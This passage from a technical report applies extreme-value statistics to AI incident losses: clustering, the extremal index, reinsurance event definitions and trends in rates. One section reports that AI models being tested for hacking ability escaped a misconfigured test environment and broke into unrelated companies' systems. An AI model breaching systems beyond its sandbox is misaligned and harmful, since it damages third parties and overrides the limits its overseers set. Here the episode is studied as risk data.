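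For 296 deepfake incidents, the variance-to-mean ratio was 1.85 even after adjusting for time, media attention and the availability of deepfake software. The study attributes this to viral cases, such as the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024. A Poisson model has a ratio of 1, and the excess is too large to be chance under that model. But some of it may come from the correction for late reports, which multiplied the counts for the most recent months by up to five. Multiplying a Poisson count by five also multiplies its variance-to-mean ratio by five.

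Elsewhere, the same paper gives variance-to-mean ratios of 12 to 14 for both sets. These conflict with 1.2 and 1.85 and probably come from counting by report date. The 75 vehicle incidents generated 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each brings a burst of 7.5 articles on average, the article count has a variance-to-mean ratio of at least 7.5, which reflects how newspapers cover accidents rather than any clustering of the accidents.

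The vehicle counts imply a monthly ψ of about 0.34. If AI losses above $10m had the same dispersion, the yearly ψ would be between 0.03 and 0.34, and the return period of a $1bn incident would be between 60.5 and 60.7 years. That assumption is very uncertain, because most of the vehicle incidents were minor and nobody appears to have tested AI losses by size. Abraham and colleagues also considered Hawkes processes, but they had too few incidents to fit one reliably, so we can't yet tell from the AI record whether severe incidents attract more imitators than small ones.

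## Severe incidents that share a cause

When incidents cluster but their sizes are independent, one billion-dollar loss is seldom accompanied by another, so the largest incidents still arrive almost as a Poisson process. But if a flaw in a widely used model lets an attacker take full control of any system that runs it, many customers may suffer severe losses at once, and the sizes are no longer independent. This kind of clustering multiplies the return period of the rarest incidents, whereas over-dispersion adds only a year or so. It also makes the worst incident of a year a poor guide to the year's total.

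### The extremal index

Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index, θ, a number from 0 to 1 that is roughly one divided by the mean number of extreme incidents in a cluster. When θ is 1, extremes come one at a time. When θ is 0.5, they tend to come in pairs, as Ribatet, Ouarda and colleagues (2008) wrote about river floods in *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure*.

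To see how θ enters the return period, take a year of n observations, each of which has a probability F(x) of being no larger than x. If they were independent, the chance that none exceeded x would be F(x)^n. For dependent observations, Ribatet and colleagues use a result that Lindgren and Rootzén published in 1987:

P(annual maximum ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ).

The year's maximum therefore behaves as if there were only nθ independent observations. The expected number above x is still λ = n × (1 − F(x)), and when large values are rare, F(x)^n is close to exp(−λ). The chance of a year with nothing above x is then exp(−θλ), which gives

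p = 1 − exp(−θλ), and T = 1/(1 − exp(−θλ)).

AI incidents aren't a series of daily readings, but counting clusters gives the same formula. If incidents above x arrive at a rate of λ and each cluster contains 1/θ of them on average, clusters arrive at a rate of θλ. A year has no incident above x only if it has no cluster. This version assumes that clusters follow a Poisson process and that none continues into the next year.

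For rare incidents, T is about ARI/θ, plus the usual half year.

### The constructed example with θ = 0.25

Suppose the four incidents a year above $10m all come from shared flaws. Flaws appear independently, one a year on average, and each causes exactly four incidents of equal size. The incident rate and the severity curve are the same as before, and θ is 0.25.

| | Harm above $10m | Harm above $100m | Harm above $1bn |
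|---|---|---|---|
| Average recurrence interval, years | 0.25 | 3.47 | 60 |
| Return period, independent incidents, years | 1.02 | 3.99 | 60.5 |
| Return period, ψ = 2, years | 1.50 | 4.91 | 61.5 |
| Return period, θ = 0.25, years | 1.58 | 14.4 | 240.5 |
| Incidents per bad year, θ = 0.25 | 6.33 | 4.15 | 4.01 |

At $10m, the shared flaws have about the same effect as over-dispersion with a ψ of 2. At $1bn, they quadruple the return period to about 240 years. Billion-dollar incidents occur in fewer years, with an average of four in each year that has any.

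Testing only the incidents above $10m for over-dispersion would not reveal the problem. Their yearly count has a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, which gives a ψ of 0.75. Here ψ rises with the threshold, to 10 at $100m and 180 at $1bn, because raising the threshold removes or keeps all four incidents from a flaw together. An analyst who assumed that ψ stayed at 0.75 would wrongly put the return period for $1bn at 60.9 years. A real record would rarely contain enough billion-dollar incidents to measure ψ at that level.

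The result depends on the four incidents having similar sizes. If the sizes were independent, a flaw that caused one incident above $1bn would have only about a 1% chance of causing another, and θ at that level would be 0.99. An insurer therefore needs to know whether a loss is enormous because of the flaw or because of the customer's circumstances. The largest losses come together if the flaw itself makes them large, for example by exposing every customer's payment system. If one loss is large because that victim runs a stock exchange and the others are small businesses, it will usually be alone in its cluster.

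A single value of θ also doesn't show how cluster sizes vary. Suppose that half of the incidents above $1bn are unconnected and the other half occur in clusters of four. Four in five clusters are single incidents, the mean cluster has 1.6 incidents, and θ is 0.625. The return period is about 96 years. The same θ could also describe a world where most clusters are single incidents or pairs, where an insurer would need much less capital than it would for occasional clusters of four.

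### Grouping incidents into clusters

Estimating θ usually starts with declustering, which means sorting the incidents above a threshold into groups that belong together. The simplest way is to start a new cluster whenever a long enough quiet spell separates two incidents. Suppose that a record has 12 incidents above $10m, on these invented days:

100, 101, 103, 106, 420, 421, 425, 431, 900, 902, 903, 909

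If clusters must be at least seven days apart, the 12 incidents form three clusters of four, and θ is 3/12, or 0.25. With a minimum gap of five days, there are five clusters and θ is 0.42. With a minimum of three days, there are seven clusters and θ is 0.58. Ribatet and colleagues call the choice of gap "quite subjective", and it affects the return period.

Statisticians call this method the runs estimator. *On the Computation of the Extremal Index for Time Series* (Caby, Faranda and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula of this form: the number of extreme values followed by a set number of quiet observations, divided by the total number of extreme values. Only the last extreme value in a cluster is followed by that many quiet observations, so the numerator equals the number of clusters.

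Ferro and Segers proposed an alternative in 2003, the intervals estimator, which doesn't require the analyst to choose a quiet spell. It uses the gaps between successive extremes. Measure them in units of the average gap, so that their mean is 1. For very high thresholds, a share 1 − θ of the gaps lie within clusters and are close to zero. The other gaps lie between clusters and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/θ. The mean of the squared gaps is then θ × 2/θ², or 2/θ. Solving for θ gives

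θ = 2 × (mean gap)² / (mean squared gap).

The more the incidents bunch together, the larger the squared gaps become relative to the mean, and the smaller the estimate of θ. The full estimator caps θ at 1 and, when the longest gap is more than two time steps, makes a small correction for dates in whole steps:

θ = min{1, 2 × [Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² / [(N − 1) × Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)]},

where N is the number of extremes and Tᵢ are the N − 1 gaps between them. For the invented record, this gives 0.37. The estimate is higher than 0.25 because the record has only two long gaps, of 314 and 469 days, and they differ less than long exponential gaps usually do. With so few clusters, neither method can measure θ precisely.

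The estimate of θ also depends on the time step. In *Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension*, del Amo, Datseris and Holland (2024) warn that the most common method of estimating θ gives ambiguous results when data from a continuous process come at fixed intervals. If an analyst recorded only whether each week had a severe incident, the 12 invented incidents would fill six weeks, in three pairs, and θ would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. The return period would not change as long as the rate also counted weeks with a severe incident, because six weeks times 0.5 and 12 incidents times 0.25 both give three clusters. Combining the weekly θ with the daily rate would double the number of clusters to six.

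θ equals one divided by the mean cluster size for the simple clusters in the constructed example, but this relation fails in unusual cases. Caby and colleagues mention one such case, an artificial process built by Abadi and others.

Ribatet and colleagues tried to avoid subjective grouping and discarding all but the largest value in each cluster. Their model links each day's river flow to the previous day's, so it can use every day above the threshold. To estimate θ, they simulated 100 series of 2,000 steps each from the fitted model, applied the intervals estimator to each series, and averaged the results. They tested the model on short stretches cut from longer records of 50 French rivers, and its best version estimated flood levels more accurately than conventional threshold methods. This approach would be hard to transfer to AI losses, which have no equivalent of a daily flow because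 most days have no loss.

### Why annual maxima need no correction

A GEV curve fitted to annual maxima needs no adjustment for the extremal index θ because the maxima already reflect how incidents cluster. If four billion-dollar incidents fall in the same year, that year contributes only the largest of them, and the years left without a billion-dollar incident contribute smaller maxima.

In terms of the curve, clustering replaces λ_u with θλ_u in the link between threshold excesses and annual maxima:

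τ = σ(θλ_u)^ξ, and μ = u + σ[(θλ_u)^ξ − 1]/ξ.

In the constructed example, θλ_u is exactly 1, so the location and scale are both $10m, down from $35.4m and $30.3m for independent incidents, while the shape is still 0.8. The correct 100-year level for the worst incident is $493m, about a third of the $1,500m for independent incidents. Fitting a long enough list of annual maxima would give these values without any knowledge of clusters.

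Threshold data are different, because the sizes of the excesses contain no information about their order. del Amo and colleagues illustrate this with a series of independent random values and a second series in which each entry is the larger of two neighbouring values from the first. Each very large value appears twice in a row in the second series, so its θ is one half. The excesses over a high threshold follow the same distribution in both series, but the maxima don't. Shuffling the second series would break up the pairs without changing the sizes of the excesses.

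They conclude that the threshold method doesn't require θ. This is right for the distribution of excesses, but a return level also depends on how often clusters occur. Youngman therefore includes θ in the return-level formula for threshold excesses and leaves it out of the one for annual maxima. With the logarithm that turns a return period into a rate, the threshold formula is

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × {[θλ_u / −ln(1 − 1/T)]^ξ − 1}.

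An analyst must apply the correction only once, because declustering and then counting clusters already gives a rate of θλ_u. Multiplying that rate by 0.25 again would lower the 100-year level in the example from $493m to $161m.

### Extremes in cyberattack traffic

*Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) estimated θ for attacks on a honeypot, a set of decoy computers that records anyone who tries to connect. The honeypot had 166 internet addresses and ran for five periods in 2010 and 2011. The researchers counted attacks per hour and treated the busiest hours as extremes.

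In a 54-day period, 130 hours exceeded the threshold and θ was 0.60, which implies an average of 1.67 extreme hours per burst. In an 80-day period, 96 hours exceeded a stricter threshold and θ was 0.33, which implies about three per burst. In the other three periods, of 18 to 47 days, no single GPD fitted the extremes from start to finish, so Zhan and colleagues used GPDs whose scale or shape changed over time.

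Their cluster counts agree with only one of these values. The longer period had 31 clusters, and 31/96 is 0.32. The shorter one had 95 clusters, and 95/130 is 0.73 rather than 0.60. The gap may come from using different methods for the cluster count and for θ, and it noticeably changes the return periods.

Neither value should go into a calculation of AI losses. In this data, θ measures how long a burst of traffic lasts, and the honeypot logged every connection as an attack, including failed ones that did no harm. The estimated shapes of 0.36 and 0.16 describe connections per hour, not money. Zhan and colleagues use "return period" for the average gap between extremes, or average recurrence interval. Their return-level formula leaves out θ, which is correct for that meaning but would give too high a level for the worst hour of a year.

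### Four developers and one test contractor

In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed such breaches separately, and for several weeks the breaches looked like independent failures.

All four developers had used the same contractor, Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests on AI models. Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the breaches were all part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The test environment had access to the open internet when it should have had none.

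| Developer | Known breaches in Irregular's tests | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 30 July |
| OpenAI | at least 1 | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | 18 September |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which described it as the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). The July attack on Hugging Face does not belong to this cluster because the agents had a different route to the internet. Two cases from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute do not belong to it either. One involved an OpenAI model (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). In the other, the testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

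Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches reflect a problem with managing a supplier, because they all came from one misconfigured test environment. If four developers had lost control of four models, the breaches would instead be evidence about what the models can do. The common cause also matters for the return period, because eight breaches from one cause are weak evidence about how often such causes arise.

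I would still keep part of the first reading, because the misconfiguration gave models from four developers the opportunity, but the models still had to break in.

Grouping these breaches by date would not have worked. Starting a new cluster after a gap of 14 days or more between disclosures gives two clusters, because Google's announcement came 44 days after Meta's. A five-day gap gives three. Both rules would also include the unrelated case that the UK institute reported on 4 August. Grouping by the dates of the breaches themselves works no better. Anthropic's took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry that covers all three, and the attack on Hugging Face fell within the same period.

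Incidents can also appear clustered because they were discovered together. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that it started the review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Such a review could have found three unrelated breaches on the same day too.

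An analyst therefore needs to group AI incidents by cause, so incident records need a field for the cause. The right unit of counting still depends on the purpose. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic counted these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. An insurer that covered Irregular's liability to everyone affected might treat the breaches at all four developers as one claim.

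The size of a cluster may also remain unknown for some time. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. Five breaches from this cause were publicly known at that point, and eight were known six weeks later. A recent cluster will often look smaller than it is, which makes the estimate of θ too high and the return period too short.

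A single cluster is too little data to estimate θ as one-eighth. The public accounts also describe stolen credentials and data rather than losses in dollars, so it isn't clear whether any of the breaches would exceed the $10m threshold of the constructed example.

For a given number of severe incidents, clustering reduces the number of bad years only when the incidents fall in the same year. If a flaw causes two severe incidents in November and two more the following February, all four belong to one cluster but produce two bad years. The clustering caused by a flaw that stays hidden for years would therefore affect the annual return period less than the flaw's total number of incidents suggests.

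### One large loss or several

An insurer that covers many companies pays their total losses for the year, so it needs to know what makes that total large. When incidents arrive independently and their losses have a heavy tail, a large total usually comes from one enormous loss.

In the constructed example with independent incidents, a year's total is much more likely to exceed $1bn through one incident above $1bn than through two or more above $500m. The first has a 1.65% chance of happening in a year and the second 0.076%, a ratio of about 22. For a total above $10bn, one incident that large is about 380 times as likely as two above $5bn. This is because doubling the size of a loss in the heavy tail cuts its probability by a factor of only about 2.4, while requiring a second rare loss in the same year multiplies two small probabilities.

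If losses instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance that two independent losses both exceeded half of some amount would equal the chance that a single loss exceeded the full amount.

In the constructed example, a year with a total above $1bn has about a 79% chance of including a single incident above $1bn. When both thresholds are $10bn, the chance is about 97%. If incidents are independent, an insurer worried about the most extreme totals can learn most of what it needs from the worst incident.

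A shared cause removes this shortcut. At the same average rate of one incident every 60 years, four or more independent incidents above $1bn would fall in the same year with a probability of

(1/60)⁴ / 24 ≈ 3 in a billion,

or about once in 300 million years. When a shared flaw produces them in fours, it happens about once in 240 years. The second figure is more than a million times the first, although both analysts would agree on the rate of billion-dollar incidents and on the severity curve. An insurer that assumed independence would see no reason to hold capital for four such losses at once.

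### Occurrence and aggregate loss curves

Catastrophe modellers draw two curves. The occurrence curve gives the probability that the largest loss in a year exceeds a given amount, and the aggregate curve gives the probability that the year's total loss exceeds it. Insurers often shorten "aggregate exceedance probability" to AEP, but engineers use AEP for "annual exceedance probability", so a figure labelled AEP may refer to either the year's worst event or its total loss.

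The next table gives points on both curves for the constructed example, as return periods in years. The figures for totals are approximate.

| Amount | Worst incident, independent | Worst incident, θ = 0.25 | Annual total, independent | Annual total, θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 60 | 240 | 48 | 36 |
| $4bn | 340 | 1,350 | 320 | 230 |
| $10bn | 1,060 | 4,260 | 1,040 | 740 |

When severe incidents share a cause, a very large worst incident becomes four times rarer, because there are fewer separate chances of one, but a very large annual total becomes more common. The average annual total is $240m whether or not incidents share a cause, so an insurer's average claims would stay the same, but it would need more capital for a bad year.

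The increase in the risk of a large total is smaller than one might expect. Four equal incidents exceed a combined amount x when each of them exceeds x/4, and flaws arrive only a quarter as often as incidents. For very large totals, the two effects combine to multiply the probability by

θ^(1 − 1/ξ),

which is 1.41 when θ is 0.25 and ξ is 0.8. With a lighter tail, at a ξ of 0.5, the factor would be 4. At a ξ of 1, it would be 1, because a single incident would already be so likely to dominate that replacing it with four smaller ones would gain nothing. Clustering thus matters most to the aggregate curve when individual losses are not extremely heavy-tailed. The formula assumes that every flaw causes the same number of equal losses, and a real portfolio would have a mixture.

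The definition of an event also changes the occurrence curve. For the same losses, the return period for an event above $1bn is 43 years if the insurer treats all the losses from one flaw as a single event, and 240 years if it treats each customer's loss as an event. Assuming independence would give 60 years.

This choice matters in reinsurance, where a contract may pay for each event but limit the number of payments. Suppose a contract pays an insurer $100m whenever a single customer's loss exceeds $500m, which happens once every 25 years on average. With no limit on the number of payments, the expected cost is about $4m a year whether or not the losses cluster.

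| Expected cost a year | Independent incidents | θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First payment in a year | $3.9m | $1.0m |
| All later payments in that year | $0.1m | $3.0m |

A reinsurer that assumed independence would charge almost four times too much for the first payment and far too little for the rest.

Insurers have long faced this problem with European windstorms. The storms Lothar and Martin struck France within two days in December 1999, and an insurer with reinsurance for only one storm would have had to pay for the other itself. Many reinsurance contracts for wind damage include an "hours clause", which treats all losses within a fixed period, often 72 hours, as one event. The clause is a form of declustering that both parties agree on in advance.

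Grouping losses by a period of hours suits storms, which pass quickly. It would split the breaches in Irregular's tests into several events, even though they came from one misconfiguration, because they were spread over months. A clause that grouped losses by common cause would keep them together, but the insurer and the reinsurer would have to agree on the cause, which might mean choosing between one contractor's error and four developers' separate failures to check it.

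## Rates that change from year to year

All the return periods so far assume that every year has the same odds. They allow for busier years and clusters of incidents, but they treat 2030 as no more dangerous than 2027. A 60-year return period for a $1bn incident therefore assumes that AI use and the harm it does will hold steady until about 2086, which seems very unlikely. When the rate changes, "return period" can mean at least two things, and in the constructed example their values can differ by a factor of seven.

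### Two figures in place of one

If the probability p of a bad year is constant, the average wait for one is 1/p years. When p changes from year to year, there is no single value to invert. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023), which concerns design against extreme conditions, calls a long-term average return period meaningless in this setting.

One replacement for the return period is the expected wait from a stated start date. This is the average number of years from, say, 1 January 2027 up to and including the first year whose worst incident exceeds the chosen size. It still measures a wait, but it changes with the start date and depends on the rate in every future year.

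The other is the probability for one named year, such as 2027. An analyst can still quote 1/p for that year, but the result is the average wait only if every later year has the same probability as 2027. Towe and colleagues consider the return period unhelpful when floods follow a trend, while the annual probability remains useful.

A less common option is to define the return level by an expected count. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021) defines the n-year return level as the wind speed expected to be exceeded once over the next n years, where the expected count is the sum of each year's probability of exceeding that speed.

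### Waiting times under a changing rate

Let λ(t) be the rate of incidents above the chosen size at time t. If incidents are still independent of one another, they form a *non-homogeneous Poisson process*, which is a Poisson process whose rate varies over time. The expected number of incidents in the first w years is the area under the rate curve:

Λ(w) = ∫₀^w λ(t) dt.

The earlier argument for an empty year carries over, except that each slice of time now has its own small chance of an incident. The chance of no incident in w years is exp[−Λ(w)]. The mean wait for the first incident is the area under this curve:

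ARI = ∫₀^∞ exp[−Λ(w)] dw.

When the rate changes from year to year, the average recurrence interval (ARI) is only the average wait from the start date to the first incident, because later gaps will be shorter if the rate is rising and longer if it is falling.

The return period, which counts whole years, is a sum instead:

T = 1 + exp[−Λ(1)] + exp[−Λ(2)] + …

The probability for year k alone is 1 − exp{−[Λ(k) − Λ(k − 1)]}. Dell'Aira and colleagues derive both waiting-time formulas. With a constant rate, the first reduces to 1/λ and the second to Langbein's formula.

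### The constructed example with 50% growth

Suppose that the rate of incidents above $1bn starts at 1/60 a year and grows smoothly by 50% a year. Like the rest of the example, this growth is invented. The expected number of incidents in the first w years is then

Λ(w) = (1.5^w − 1) / (60 × ln 1.5).

The median wait is the w at which Λ(w) equals ln 2, or 0.693. Here it is 7.1 years, compared with 41.6 years at a constant rate. Over five years, Λ is 0.271, so the chance of at least one incident is 24%, compared with 8% at a constant rate.

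| Yearly change in the rate | Chance in the first year | Chance within five years | Median wait, years | Mean wait, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 1.5% | 4.9% | none | infinite |
| Constant | 1.7% | 8.0% | 41.6 | 60 |
| Grows 50% | 2.0% | 24% | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Doubles | 2.4% | 53% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The first-year chance barely changes, since there has been little time for growth. With 50% growth it is 2.03%, and its inverse is 49 years. The expected wait in whole years, T, is 7.3. Either figure could be reported as "the return period of a $1bn incident", and a reader could not tell which one it was.

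The mean wait also depends on when counting starts. If it starts three years later, when the rate would be 3.4 times as high, the mean wait would be 4.3 years instead of 6.8.

Growth also changes how the mean wait compares with the median. At a constant rate, the mean is well above the median because a few waits last for centuries. With 50% growth, after a decade the rate is close to one incident a year, so very long waits almost disappear and the mean drops slightly below the median.

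### An infinite wait for a near-certain event

If the rate falls by 20% a year, the expected number of billion-dollar incidents over all future time is 0.075, so there is a 93% chance that none ever happens. The mean wait is infinite because it includes futures in which no incident happens, and no median exists because the chance of an incident never reaches one half.

A falling rate can make the mean wait infinite even when incidents are common. If the rate of incidents above $10m starts at four a year and falls by 20% a year, there is a 97% chance of an incident in the first year, and the median wait is about nine weeks. The mean wait is still infinite, because there is a chance of about one in 61 million that no incident ever happens.

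*Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* makes the general point that an event can be likely within a finite time and still have an infinite return period. Such an event can even be certain to happen eventually. If the rate t years from now were 1/(1 + t) a year, the chance of no incident by then would also be 1/(1 + t). That chance shrinks to zero, but so slowly that the area under its curve, which equals the mean wait, is infinite.

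### Does Langbein's formula survive a trend?

Dell'Aira and colleagues claim that Langbein's formula still holds when rates change, as long as the analyst calculates T and ARI with the waiting-time formulas above. They tested this on two invented rivers whose flood rates changed over 15 years and then stayed level. Floods above the lowest threshold rose from five a year to ten on one river and fell to 2.5 a year on the other. The pairs of T and ARI moved only along Langbein's curve. They also offer a proof that the formula holds "regardless of any specific temporal variations in the distribution parameters".

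Langbein's formula does not hold in general when the rate changes from year to year. Suppose that a company will switch on an AI system exactly one year from now, and that the system will then fail almost at once. The rate is zero for a year and very high afterwards. The first incident comes just after the first year ends, so the ARI is close to 1. The first bad year is the second, so T is close to 2, but Langbein's formula gives 1.58 for an ARI of 1.

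The opposite case is a year in which no incident can happen until 31 December, when one is nearly certain. The ARI is again close to 1. T is also close to 1, but the formula still gives 1.58 for it.

These cases mark the limits of the error. As with a constant rate, the gap between T and the ARI is the average part of a year left after the first incident, which can't be less than zero or more than a year:

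ARI ≤ T ≤ ARI + 1.

Langbein's formula always gives a value inside this range, so it is never wrong by as much as a year.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix D, does not cover the case of the delayed launch. It stretches and squeezes time until the rate is constant, and the formula holds in this altered time. But a year of altered time isn't a calendar year, as Dell'Aira and colleagues acknowledge, so they also check the two extremes in the original timescale. As the ARI approaches zero, T approaches 1. When the ARI is very long, T is about ARI + 1/2. Both results agree with the curve, but they don't establish what happens at intermediate values, such as an ARI of 1.

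The change of timescale requires the rate to always be above zero, which rules out the year with no risk. This is a technicality, because a rate of one in a million during that year would satisfy the requirement and leave T almost exactly at 2. The important assumption is in the appendix's step for long waits, which allows the rate to vary but requires it to stay close to zero. A sudden jump to a very high rate violates this assumption. If the rate were zero for 60 years and then very high, T would be 61, but the formula would give 60.5.

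That last error is trivial. The formula is a good approximation if the rate changes little within any single year, or if the wait is so long that half a year doesn't matter. The example with 50% growth meets the first condition well enough. Its ARI is 6.82 years, from which Langbein's formula gives a return period of 7.34 years. The exact value is 7.32, a difference of about four days. The approximation would be worse if incidents were frequent and risk jumped tenfold on the day of a model release.

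### Use, hazard per use and reporting

Growth of 50% a year has to come from somewhere. The rate of incidents equals exposure, meaning the amount of AI use in which incidents can occur, multiplied by the hazard per unit of use. If use triples every year and the hazard per use halves, the rate grows by 50%. The number of incidents on a public list also depends on the share that people notice and report:

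recorded incidents = exposure × hazard per unit of use × share recorded.

Confusing the last factor with the others leads to large errors. Suppose the rate in the example grows by 50% a year and the share of incidents reaching a list rises by 20% a year. The list will then grow by 80% a year. An analyst who treated all of that as growth in incidents would put the five-year chance of a $1bn incident at 40% instead of 24%.

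Whether the calculation should include exposure depends on who the return period is for. A reinsurer covering the whole market needs the total incident rate, which includes growth in use. A firm whose own use is steady needs the incident rate per use, which might be falling while the total rises.

The trend also has to be for incidents of the right size. On the second of Dell'Aira and colleagues' invented rivers, ordinary floods became rarer while extreme ones became more common. Something similar could happen with AI losses. If the rate of incidents above $10m halved to two a year but the scale of the excesses doubled to $20m, billion-dollar incidents would come every 51 years instead of every 60, but a count of incidents above $10m would show only the fall in frequency.

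### Crashes per mile

Autonomous vehicles have the best data, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and because miles are a natural unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to compare 2024 with 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven, estimated | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
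| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

At these rates, crashes at a company that drove ten million miles a year would have fallen from about 94 a year to 54, while the industry's total nearly doubled. Most of the crashes caused property damage, not injuries.

The mileage is the weak part of the calculation. An industry association publishes running totals, but for dates that don't match calendar years, so Mengesha and colleagues interpolated to get 2024. For 2025, they started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using its share of the industry. They estimated that share by averaging two figures, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Treating a share of crashes as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its rivals do, which is part of what the calculation is meant to find out.

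Using the 49% alone would put the 2025 mileage at about 234 million and the rate at 4.4 crashes per million miles. Using the 68% alone would give about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. Both rates are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, but the fall could be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

Abraham and colleagues studied a longer period in California, where companies must report their autonomous miles to the state. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was flat. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, but a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). They conclude that the incident counts reflect growth in deployment rather than growth in risk. The result is compatible with that, but also with no change in the rate per mile. The incidents also appear to come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies mostly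 on press coverage, so some of any fall could be due to reporters losing interest in minor crashes.

When Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies had to report to California, the monthly correlation was only 0.12. Allowing for late press coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. They also used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Vehicles are one of the most closely watched uses of AI, so if press reports track collisions this poorly, a trend in press reports of other AI incidents is weak evidence of a trend in harm.

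### Incidents per use of general-purpose AI

Chatbots and AI agents have no standard unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. Trout and colleagues built a substitute from two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those on banned accounts and removed content. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending, with double weight on spending.

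By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio after dropping each source in turn, and its 2025 value ranged from 11% to 31%. Dropping up to two sources at a time gave 45 versions of the ratio in all. The ratio fell in 44 of them, and the exception had almost no data for 2023.

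These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any one source, but they can't establish that the sources measure the right things, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. Banned accounts and removed content include harm that the companies prevented. Newer models also process far more text for a given task, which inflates usage. Because there are only three yearly data points, Trout and colleagues call the analysis descriptive.

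Their closest like-for-like comparison uses data from OpenAI alone. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI could be hiding a larger improvement, but the difference between 12% and 56% is a reason to be cautious about the 80% fall.

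Even if the fall in hazard per use is real, it doesn't make a large incident somewhere in the world less likely. The incident index nearly doubled each year because use grew faster than the hazard per use fell. If incidents above $1bn grew at the same rate, which nobody has shown, they would be close to the last row of the table for the constructed example. Trout and colleagues point out that their ratio gives no information about how losses are distributed, and they suspect that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

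Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm reaches a similar result using a different method. It estimates that the number of US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about a third. However, the study calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by failure rates based on OpenAI's own tests. The improvement per conversation therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's test results, which the study also applied to every other company's chatbots.

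Changes in the rate of deliberate misuse are even harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find a trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and gave up. In their data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, but attackers don't report their failures. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They accept that this reflects the availability of tools rather than the number of deepfakes people make. These gaps matter for return periods because a deliberate attack is one of the more plausible ways for an AI incident to cost $1bn.

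### A probability over a stated horizon

Some engineers who design for a changing climate work from the lifetime of the structure instead of a return period. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) gives the example of an offshore wind farm designed to last 30 years. With a constant 1% chance of failure each year, it would have a 74% chance of surviving that long. If the waves are changing, the engineer looks for the design sea conditions that give the same 74% chance over the 30 years, allowing the risk to differ from year to year. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) similarly uses the probability that the worst event of the whole planning period stays below a given size, and attributes the approach to Rootzén and Katz in 2013.

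The same calculation works for AI losses. The chance of at least one incident over a horizon of H years is

1 − exp[−Λ(H)].

Suppose an insurer prepares for the 100-year incident, which does $1.5bn of harm in the constructed example. If the incident rate stays constant, the chance of a larger incident within five years is 4.9%. If the rate grows by 50% a year at every size, the insurer would have to prepare for an incident of about $3.9bn to keep that chance at 4.9%.

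The probability of an incident within a fixed horizon is the figure to publish when rates are changing. It is always defined, even when the expected wait is infinite, and it doesn't depend on rates after the horizon. If growth in the example stopped after five years, the mean wait would rise from 6.8 years to 10.6, but the five-year probability would still be 24%. An analyst may be able to defend a five-year forecast of AI use but has very little chance of defending a sixty-year one.

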